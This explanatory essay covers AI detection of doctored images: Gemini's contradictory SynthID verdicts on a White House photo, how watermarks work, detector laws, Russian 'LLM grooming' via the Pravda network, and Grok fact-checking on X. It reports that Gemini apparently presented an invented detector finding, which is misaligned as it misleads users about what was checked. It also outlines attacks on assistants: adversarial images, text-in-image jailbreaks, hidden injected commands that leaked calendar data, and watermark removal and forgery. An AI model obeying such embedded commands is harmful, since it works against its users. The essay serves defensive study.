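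The picture showed the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and activist in Minnesota, over a protest at a church where an immigration official serves as a pastor. Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, had posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that about half an hour later the White House account posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong in tears and called her a "far-left agitator". Image search tools found no earlier copy of the crying version. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, watched the arrest and said she was calm throughout.

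The White House did not dispute the alteration. Its spokesman Kaelan Dorr wrote that "the memes will continue". Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told the Associated Press that people who spend their lives online would recognise the picture as a meme, but that grandparents might not, because it looks real (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*).

To find out which tool had altered the White House picture, journalists at The Intercept uploaded it to Gemini, along with a cropped and re-encoded copy and Noem's photograph, and asked about SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reproduces the replies. In the first, Gemini cited SynthID results and said that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the White House picture and its copy, while Noem's photograph appeared to be the original.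 The Intercept published that finding.

Google then told the journalists that it could not reproduce the result and asked whether they could. They tried again, naming SynthID in the question. Gemini did not mention SynthID in its reply, called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", although the question was about the version in which she cries. On a third attempt, less than an hour later, Gemini cited SynthID and said that Google's AI had not made the image, but that the tool could not determine whether another company's AI had.

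Google never explained the difference. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager, said that the company was trying to understand it and that "none of us here have been able to" repeat the first result. Jabbari kept asking for the exact prompt. The Intercept had not saved it, but had given Google the files and enough detail for the company to search its own logs. Jabbari's final reply was, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

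The second answer was wrong in any case, because Noem's post shows that somebody altered the picture. The first and third answers disagree only about whether Google's AI was involved, and no public evidence settles that.

### How SynthID marks a picture and finds the mark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind built. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder watermarks a finished picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is higher when the watermark seems to be present. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any image generator, including another company's.

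A mark would be of little use if it vanished when someone cropped the picture or posted it on social media, so the designers train the networks on altered pictures. For a picture x, an encoder f, a decoder g and a random alteration τ, training minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term penalizes missing the mark in a marked picture after the alteration, and the second penalizes finding a mark in an unmarked picture after the same alteration. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture below a limit ε. A higher limit would make the mark more likely to survive alteration but easier to see.

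Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version that Google supplies to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, such as rotation, compression, noise, photo filters and overlaid text. They set the decoder to falsely report a mark in about one in 1,000 unmarked pictures. It detected 99.98% of marks when each alteration was applied at random strength and 99.72% when each was at full strength. Its lowest rate was 98.06%, for combinations of alterations at full strength. The best rival method detected 90.6% at random strength and 83.4% at full strength. These are Google's own figures for everyday alterations, and they don't cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark.

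The error rate in the test was a choice, because the decoder's score does not divide pictures cleanly into two groups. Some unmarked pictures score high by chance, and some marked ones score low after rough treatment. Gowal and colleagues therefore compare each new score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked examples scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of unmarked examples. If there are 9,999 of them and four score at least as high as the new picture, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that reports a mark only when p is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most one unmarked picture in 1,000 on average, as long as the pictures people upload resemble the examples. A matching calculation with marked examples shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked picture. If the score is plausible for both groups, the detector can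 decline to decide. Google's help page tells users that some results will be unclear, for instance because the picture has too little detail to hold a mark or because the edit was probably too small.

The mark can also carry a message, such as whose generator made the picture. In SynthID-O the message is 136 bits long, and it is more fragile than the mark itself. After combined alterations at full strength, the decoder still found 98% of the marks but read only 89% of the bits correctly, which leaves about 14 wrong bits per message. A detector can therefore find a mark reliably without being able to identify its source, unless the message has spare bits for correcting errors.

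### From the detector to the answer

A person who asks Gemini about a picture sees neither the score nor the threshold. Android Authority reports that SynthID appears among Gemini's connected apps, which means it is a separate tool the chatbot can call. When Google extended the check to video, it said that Gemini scans for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to write a response. For the answer to be right, the language model has to call the detector, the software has to send the right file, the detector has to score it correctly, the result has to be matched to that file, and the model has to report it accurately.

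In The Intercept's second attempt, Gemini probably never called the detector, even though the journalists had asked for SynthID by name. It seems to have judged the photograph by its appearance instead. Google's help page may encourage this kind of failure, since it includes "Is this a real video?" among its recommended questions. No watermark check can answer that question, so the language model has to supply the rest of the answer.

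The clearest evidence that results can change between the detector and the reply comes from Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site. Schenk's *Warning* describes how its staff got contradictory answers about one video in July 2026 and looked for the cause. Schenk made a picture of a confused robot with Gemini, photographed a confused fact-checker with a phone, and made a short video of each. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded a real or an AI-made file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its opposite and asked again. Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file in all four chats, so it reported watermarks in real files and none in AI-made files when they were uploaded second.

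Other Lead Stories staff reproduced the fault with different files, even when the first was an image and the second a video. After every question, a graphic showed that Gemini was contacting a verification tool, so the model apparently tried to run the check. Either the software sent the first file again or Gemini reported the old result, so the detector itself may have been working properly. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site no longer found the fault when it retested.

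That fault doesn't explain the January case well, because it would have produced the same verdict for all three of The Intercept's files, and Gemini's first answer distinguished Noem's photograph from the other two. However, the word "stoic" in the second answer suggests that Gemini confused the files.

The detector could also have made an error, but the published error rates make that unlikely. A fixed network with a fixed threshold should give the same file the same score every time. Gowal and colleagues note that Google can update the decoder at any time, but an update that reversed this one result within hours would be quite a coincidence. The chatbot more likely caused the change between the first answer and the third.

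The wording of Gemini's first answer supports this. It said technical markers showed the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", but a watermark contains no description of an edit. Gemini had Noem's version in the same chat and could see what differed, so it was mixing its own comparison with what it presented as the detector's finding. It may have invented the finding, as Copilot invented image searches in the Tow Center's test, which would explain why Google could not repeat the result. But Google had an interest in the answer and published no logs, so it remains possible that the third check missed a real mark.

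The Intercept had no easy way to check Gemini against the detector alone, because in January Google's separate detection site was open only to selected testers. Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* on 7 October that everyone could use the site, so anyone who kept the White House file can now test it without a language model. Schenk advised people who still use Gemini to start a new chat for every file. Saving the prompt and the whole conversation, as Lead Stories did, also lets others check the exchange.

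### What a result is evidence of

At the rates in Google's test, a watermarked picture is about 1,000 times as likely as an unmarked one to produce a positive result. If one in 100 of the pictures people check has a watermark, a positive result is right about 91% of the time. If five in 100 do, that rises to 98%. Claude Fable 5, judging portraits from their appearance with fakes equally rare, would be right about only 19% of the pictures it flagged. This comparison slightly favors the watermark detector because it assumes that the result reaches the user unchanged.

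A watermark check also does not depend on a picture's plausibility, which misled Grok about the state dinner. Senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital on 14 June 2026 and then made few public appearances. A picture of him in a hospital bed, connected to tubes, spread on Reddit and X. It was plausible because he had been in hospital, as a news search would have confirmed. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). In January the detector had exposed an AI-made picture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro flanked by federal agents, in the same month that American forces really did capture him.

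Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. As with a failed search for a copy, its strength depends on coverage, which here means how many generators leave marks that the detector can read. Suppose half the pictures people check are AI-made, and the detector covers the generators behind 40% of those. Finding no mark then lowers the probability that a picture is AI-made from 50% to about 38%. Coverage is probably lower for the pictures that matter most than for AI pictures in general, because a hoaxer can choose a generator that leaves no mark.

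OpenAI's guide for developers lists how an AI-made file can come back as "not_detected". Somebody may have stripped or tampered with its metadata, its watermark may have degraded, an older model or another company's model may have made it, or it may predate the marks. OpenAI's checking site therefore draws no conclusion when it finds nothing. Gemini's third answer to The Intercept included the most important of these warnings, about other companies' AI. A hurried reader could still take "not made with Google AI" to mean "not made with AI" and conclude that the image is real.

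Even a correct positive result can mislead if the picture is a retouched photograph. If somebody at Noem's department had used Google's AI to sharpen her photograph before she posted it, the file could have carried the same kind of mark as the crying version, even though the arrest happened as shown. Because Google's Nano-Banana redraws the whole photograph, how much of the picture is marked may not show how much was edited. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could cite an accurate positive result for a retouched copy.

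The reverse can happen when someone pastes a small AI-made patch into an untouched photograph. The patch may be too small to hold a readable watermark, and Gowal and colleagues list partly watermarked content among the problems that need more work. An edit as small as a changed expression on one face can reverse a picture's meaning. To learn what had changed in the arrest photograph, viewers needed Noem's version, which was available half an hour before the fake.

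### Which pictures carry marks

Watermark coverage has grown quickly since the arrest. On 19 May, OpenAI announced that it would put SynthID marks in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer channel (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The company added marks to audio on 31 July. Google's public detector will soon read marks from Apple too, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

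The checking tools cover different things, which is easy to miss:

| Tool | Whose SynthID marks it reads | Files it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's only | Images, video, audio |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's checking site | OpenAI's only | Images, audio, PDFs |

Someone who asks Gemini about a picture from ChatGPT can therefore be told that it has no mark, even though Google's own public site would find one. In a small test by eWeek's reporter, Gemini recognised a cropped picture from Google's generator but not one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's site recognised an original ChatGPT picture but missed a screenshot of it, although OpenAI gives surviving screenshots as one of its reasons for using watermarks. One failure is little evidence of how often this happens.

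Gemini allows about ten image checks a day. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's public site bars bulk queries and deletes uploads after returning a result, but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. The query limits inconvenience newsrooms, but unlimited queries would also help anyone trying to work out how to defeat the detector.

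A watermark detector can't identify AI-made pictures that were never watermarked. Grok's pictures seem to have no watermarks, and older files from companies that now use SynthID may not have them either. Google had watermarked more than 20 billion pieces of content when it published *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, but that total doesn't show what share of AI-made pictures have watermarks.

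Content Credentials, the signed records that cameras and editing programs attach to files, make up for some of the watermark's weaknesses. If someone later changes the record without a proper update, the signature no longer matches. The record can include the name of the company that signed it, a list of edits and whether any of them involved AI, which is far more information than a watermark carries. A credential could in principle have shown that Noem's photograph came from a camera and that someone then edited the copy.

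However, the record is easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting an image, or changing its file format, can destroy it. A watermark usually survives these changes but carries less information, so OpenAI and Google use both. TechInformed explains that the standard also allows software to use a watermark or a fingerprint (a compact description of the picture) to find a credential stored elsewhere. Gemini does not read credentials stored that way. It also supports only credentials that use version 2.2 or later of the standard and come from products on an approved list, so it may report a genuine credential from other software as invalid.

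Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, told the Associated Press in January 2026 that broad adoption of the standard was at least a year away. Since then, lawmakers have given companies a stronger reason to adopt it quickly.

### What the law requires of detectors

California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment delayed it to 2 August (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). From then on, companies had to offer a free detection tool if their generative AI system was available to Californians and had more than a million monthly users. A second amendment, Senate Bill 1000, took effect when it became law on 30 September 2026. It removed the user threshold, so small companies must now offer the tool too.

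The bill's text (CalMatters, 2026) renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because the tool has to read marks and is not expected to judge unmarked pictures. The tool must let users assess whether the company's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file, apart from minor changes such as cropping, sharpening or adjusting colour. It must accept an upload or a link, report any data it finds about the file's origin, and be usable from other software. Where technically feasible, the company must also put a hidden disclosure in what its system creates or alters. The disclosure must include the names of the company and the system, the time, and whether the system created the content or altered it, which would have been useful to know for the arrest photograph.

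A company may instead send its users to another organisation's tool, if that tool meets the same requirements and can read the company's marks. That could suit the companies that have adopted SynthID. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, although companies must collect users' feedback on how well the tool works. It also doesn't specify whether a company may deliver the result through a chatbot. A chatbot that skips the check, as Gemini seems to have done in January, would be a poor way to meet a duty to report what the file contains, a problem that Google's separate site avoids.

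Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as AI-made. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. The article does not itself require companies to run a public detector.

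That commitment is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which companies may choose to sign to help them comply with the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May says signatories must provide a way to detect their marks, usually for free, and present the results clearly. Smaller companies may charge if the tool is expensive to run. Bristows, another law firm, explains that signatories must also combine several techniques, such as signed metadata and watermarks, because no single technique meets all the Act's requirements.

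Forensic detection tries to recognise AI content after someone has stripped its marks. The code leaves it optional, on the grounds that the technology is not yet mature enough, and California does not require it either. A person with an unmarked picture of unknown origin therefore has no legal right to a tool that checks whether AI made it, and will probably keep asking a chatbot.

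## Deceiving the assistant: the Pravda network and attacks through the image

When an assistant finds no watermark in a picture, it often searches the web, where anyone can publish pages for it to find. The false caption that seems to have misled Grok about the Netanyahu café video was probably written for people on X, but some propagandists write for AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

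The largest suspected attempt to deceive AI assistants is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded from the high output and low readership that the articles were probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The evidence for that purpose is circumstantial, since a propaganda contractor might also publish millions of unread articles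 to impress its clients.

An assistant can find the articles when it searches the web, or its model may have been trained on them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That doesn't show that any model learned from them. The model DFRLab could test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text that ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. It could complete an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

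For a new photograph, the search route matters much more, because the model's training ended before the picture existed.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, presenting each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. When NewsGuard asked why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

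A third of the prompts were written as if by a user who wanted misinformation, so the figure overstates how often an ordinary person would get a false answer. It is also a poor measure of the network's influence. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, so at least 95 of the repetitions had no such link. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cited sources. But chatbots could also have found the claims in Russian state media or in posts by pro-Kremlin influencers, since the network copies its material from both.

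In August 2025 NewsGuard ran a similar audit with ten false claims, this time about health, politics and companies as well as international affairs. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots repeated falsehoods in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because most could now search the web and their makers had relaxed the limits on news questions.

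That title is correct but leaves out an improvement. In 2024 the chatbots gave false answers to 18% of the questions and declined to answer 31%, which leaves 51% where they debunked the false claim. A year later they debunked 65%. But they had also become somewhat less reliable when they did answer, since 26% of their answers in 2024 were false, a smaller share than a year later. Web search increased the number of both correct and false answers.

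The rates differed widely between products. Desmarais's *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* gives 57% for Inflection's Pi, 40% for ChatGPT, 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. Each chatbot answered only 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% is three answers.

### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much less to worry about. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

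Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 Pravda citations came from ten of the 13 questions. Five of those ten were taken from NewsGuard's audit, and the other five closely followed obscure stories that only Pravda sites carried, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The remaining three questions, about broad claims that the press had widely debunked, produced no Pravda citations. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have turned up for every kind of question.

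This is a good argument against the idea that propaganda has changed the models' answers in general, but a much weaker one against the idea that planted search results affect some of them. A planted page competes with every other page on the subject, so it will surface mainly where there are few others, which is the pattern the study found. Alyukov and colleagues think the network doesn't target gaps in coverage on purpose, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies everything will still fill any gaps that open, so the disagreement is mostly about intent. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, also considers the two sets of findings compatible.

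The gap between 33% and 5% also has more ordinary causes. Alyukov and colleagues tested four of the biggest chatbots, while NewsGuard tested ten and counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. Timing may have contributed too. NewsGuard had published its report in early March, so by late April the companies could have fixed the problems it described, and the chatbots could find its debunkings online. The 5% is also a shaky estimate for any wider set of questions, because the 416 answers behind it concern only 13 questions.

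An investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue supports the view that the Pravda sites themselves matter less than NewsGuard's first audit suggested. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 answers from four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of them, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded pro-Russian material.

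### Results from 2026

The largest test so far supports the calmer view. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions from the propaganda agreed with it, and the rate was even lower for questions from ordinary news. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small samples. In the NPR and NewsGuard test of written claims, which Huo reports, chatbots also debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods.

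The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports far worse results from testing only claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

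One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the question eight times and changed its answer each time. Its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to an unqualified yes.

These results are consistent if the risk of repeating propaganda depends mostly on the question. The average over 6,000 questions can be low even if the assistant usually repeats the propaganda on a few subjects. A larger sample would make that average more precise, but it wouldn't lower the risk for someone who asks about one of those subjects.

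The think tank Demos has the best evidence that somebody is deliberately building web pages to suit AI models. Its researchers tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of the answers served the group's purposes, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers.

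In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the Demos study, adds that 98% of the group's pages that the researchers audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The models cited the group's material through 437 different links, on sites that kept referring to one another. Miller calls this way of making one source look like many "synthetic laundering".

### Planted pages and fake clips

A fabricated picture of a new event nearly always appears in a data void. If the event never happened, no honest reporter has covered it, and fact-checkers need time to notice the picture and investigate. The forger can publish articles about the picture before releasing it, so that for a few hours theirs are the only pages on the subject.

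Something similar has already happened with video. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, staged a video in which supposed Ukrainian soldiers burned an effigy of Trump. In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether fighters of the Azov battalion had burned the effigy. Four answered yes and cited Pravda articles, and one of those four also offered the video as evidence.

In the August audit, NewsGuard asked about a forged report in the style of the Romanian news outlet Digi24. In the report, an AI imitation of the voice of Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated as fact that Grosu had said this, and several of them linked to Pravda sites. The audits show that widely used products took planted pages as confirmation of fabricated recordings. In both cases NewsGuard asked in words, so the audits don't show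 how the chatbots would have judged the recordings themselves.

Copies make this worse, because an assistant that finds the same story on five sites may treat it as five reports. Suppose a clip is initially as likely to be real as fake, and an article confirming it is three times as likely to appear if it is real. One article raises the probability that the clip is real to 75%. Five articles by reporters who each checked for themselves would raise it to 99.6%. Five copies of one article leave it at 75%, and if the forger wrote the original, the probability should stay at 50%. To tell these cases apart, the assistant has to find out who wrote the first version, which is harder than counting pages.

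ISD's *Link by link* found that about 900 websites, including major news outlets, had linked to Pravda articles within a year. In a sample of more than 300 English-language sites, just over 80% of the citations treated the articles as credible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia editors cited Pravda sites too. An assistant that relies on Wikipedia or a local newspaper can therefore pick up a planted claim without opening a Pravda page.

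Forgers also imitate fact-checkers. NewsGuard's *Russia's Latest Target* describes AI-made videos that a Russian operation known as Matryoshka styled as NewsGuard reports. NewsGuard describes the videos as aimed at people, but such forgeries could also be a serious problem for assistants, because many of the correct answers in Full Fact's log seem to have depended on published fact checks. A forged fact check that declares a real clip fake could mislead an assistant that relies on them.

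### Changing the pixels

A forger can also deceive an assistant by altering the image file. A vision-language model converts a picture into numbers before interpreting it, and many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in those numbers while the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image.

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, altered images to fool a program that separated AI-made pictures from photographs with an AUC of 0.95. With full access to the program, they cut the AUC to 0.0005 by changing only the least significant bit of each pixel's values, so that the program ranked nearly every fake as more authentic than nearly every photograph. Without that access, they reduced it to 0.22, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. These were laboratory tests on a specialised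 detector that is now old.

Commercial assistants have the same weakness. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline: Over 90% Success Rate Against the Strong Black-box Models of GPT-4.5/4o/o1*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked out how to alter pictures using open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, and then showed the altered pictures to OpenAI's models. They counted an attack as a success when the model described a different scene that they had chosen. The 90% figure can't be applied to authenticity judgments today, because making a model call a fake real is a different task and newer models have replaced all three. But a forger probably still doesn't need access to an assistant's inner workings to prepare an attack on it.

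### Commands inside the picture

Assistants read text in pictures, and they don't reliably distinguish text they should report from text they should obey. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) took requests that models normally refuse and presented them as text in an image. Six open models complied 82.5% of the time on average. These were laboratory tests in which the user was the attacker. Someone who hides a command in a viral picture would rely on other people to upload it, and would want the command to be invisible to them.

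In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in pictures given to deployed products. The writing appeared only after the system shrank the picture for the model, so the user saw an ordinary picture while the model received an instruction. The attack worked on Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, among others, and in one demonstration a Google tool sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. Trail of Bits gave no overall success rate, and the attack targeted private data rather than a verdict about a picture.

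In the *VisualTrust* laboratory tests, a plainly visible false claim was often enough to change a right answer, so a forger may not need a command. A false caption is also much easier to make than a hidden instruction, and it looks innocent if someone notices it.

### Removing and forging marks

The easiest attack on a provenance mark is to remove it, and for a signed record, taking a screenshot is enough. NewsGuard's test with the Sora logo shows the effect on deployed assistants most clearly. ChatGPT identified most of the videos with the logo as AI-generated, but hardly any without it.

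Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, managed it by disrupting the patterns in a picture that robust watermarks have to use. They didn't need to know which watermark the picture carried or consult a detector. Detectors then found at most 43% of the marks, even for the most resistant designs. These were laboratory tests on published academic designs, and they don't contradict Google's much higher detection figures for SynthID, which cover only everyday alterations.

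A forged watermark can make a real photograph look AI-made. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) needed only one watermarked picture to put the same kind of mark on others, again in the laboratory and on academic designs. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph may not need to forge a mark, since retouching the photograph with AI can add a genuine one.

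Forged signatures instead make a fake look like a camera original. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the service that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued. The flaw was in a product on sale, and the person who found it reported it publicly instead of using it to deceive anyone.

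Researchers and testers carried out all these attacks on files. None of the studies documents a case in which a forger used an adversarial image, a hidden command or a forged mark to get a false verdict from an assistant and then fooled the public with it. Such an attack would be hard to spot afterwards, because a deceived assistant's wrong answer looks just like the ordinary mistakes that assistants often make. The errors about the Minab graves, the café and the state dinner all have simpler explanations.

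### The forger's advantage

A forger can test images on the same assistant everyone else uses before publishing them, which takes no technical skill. In the portrait study, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted about one AI portrait in eight as real, so a forger who showed it 20 could expect two or three to pass and would publish only those. The model's measured accuracy is then a poor guide to how well it judges the pictures people see, because the forger has already discarded the ones it catches.

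An attacker can also make a weak attack much stronger by repeating it. If each altered version of a picture independently has a 5% chance of getting past a check, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. The person who later checks the picture sees only one version and usually asks once.

A successful fake then works on many people at once. A forger has to get past ten editors with different habits when ten newspapers each examine a picture, but only one system when a million people ask the same assistant. A watermark detector should give the same file the same score every time, so a file that gets past it once should get past it for everyone. A chatbot is less consistent because its answers vary with chance and wording. Even the most stable model in the portrait study changed some verdicts between runs, so some users would get the right answer about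 a fake that had fooled the assistant before.

### Defences and their limits

Ignoring the sites that carry planted pages may not stop an assistant from repeating their claims. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites to ignore. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for one. But 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the false claim without the list and 13 did with it, a difference small enough to be chance. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports something similar from NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, in which some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same claims from other unreliable sources. The network also keeps adding new domains, which can be listed only after they appear.

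Developers can filter training data in the same way. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed the Pravda network's sites before training. This helps keep the network's content out of what the model learns, but an assistant can still find the sites when it searches.

Blocking bad sites also doesn't give an assistant access to good ones. FDD (2026) points out that many quality newspapers sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. An assistant may therefore miss a newspaper's debunking of a fake, even if it ran on the front page.

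It seems to help more when the assistant tells the user where a claim comes from. In GDI's test, Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral, yet it flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, against 20% for Mistral. A careful reader of Claude's answer about Volnoye would have learned that only Russian state sources supported the claim. An assistant could do the same for a clip, for example by saying that every page confirming it appeared within an hour of the upload, on sites with no known owner. The assistant would have to say so at the start, unlike in a Meta AI answer Huo describes, which repeated a false story and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that the assistant had found no official confirmation.

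Several checks are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss one fake in 20 would all miss only one in 8,000. Three chatbots are not independent, because they may search the same web and find the same planted page. They can also share weaknesses in reading images: Li, Zhao and colleagues fooled several models with pictures prepared using other models. A watermark check, a reverse image search and a telephone call to the photographer have much less in common, so a forger would need a different method to beat each one.

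The makers of detectors can also limit who uses them and how often. Google's limits on Gemini and on its public detector slow down anyone testing altered versions one by one. But Gemini's ten or so checks a day are enough to give a forger the 40% chance in the example above, and a forger can open more accounts. Kassis and Hengartner's attack needs no queries. Restricting access further would also shut out honest users, as Google's closed detector did to The Intercept in January 2026.

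## Grok as the fact-checker of X

Many X users now check posts by asking Grok. A single company controlled by Elon Musk runs both X and Grok, and unlike a forger, who has to look for Grok's weaknesses from outside, it can change the answers directly by rewriting the assistant's instructions.

X opened Grok to non-paying users in December 2024, according to DW. In March 2025 it let them tag Grok under any post and get a public reply. Over the next six months, "@grok is this true" was the most common message people sent the bot, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Musk encouraged the habit on 5 March 2026, in the first week of the Iran war, by telling users to "fact check and ask questions about any post" with Grok, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. RTÉ also found that mentions of Grok averaged 1.27 million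 a day and reached 1.8 million on the first day of the war, though most mentions are not requests for fact-checks.

### How many people ask

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to count every English-language fact-checking request that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity, another assistant users can tag on the platform, between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of their preprint reported 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The newest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Its total is 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*.

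In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges in many languages from 7 March to 28 May 2025. A language model labelled 17.8% of the requests as verification and 36.6% as general requests for information. The verification share is more than twice what Renault and colleagues found, but the studies covered different languages and months, and the model's labels matched human labels only fairly well.

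In this sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that adoption is widespread but shallow. The figure probably understates repeat use, because the sample contains only a small part of what Grok wrote. DFRLab counted about 450,000 Grok posts in four days that June. If the sample included one reply in 20, then among users who had asked Grok ten times and appeared in the sample at all, about 79% would appear only once.

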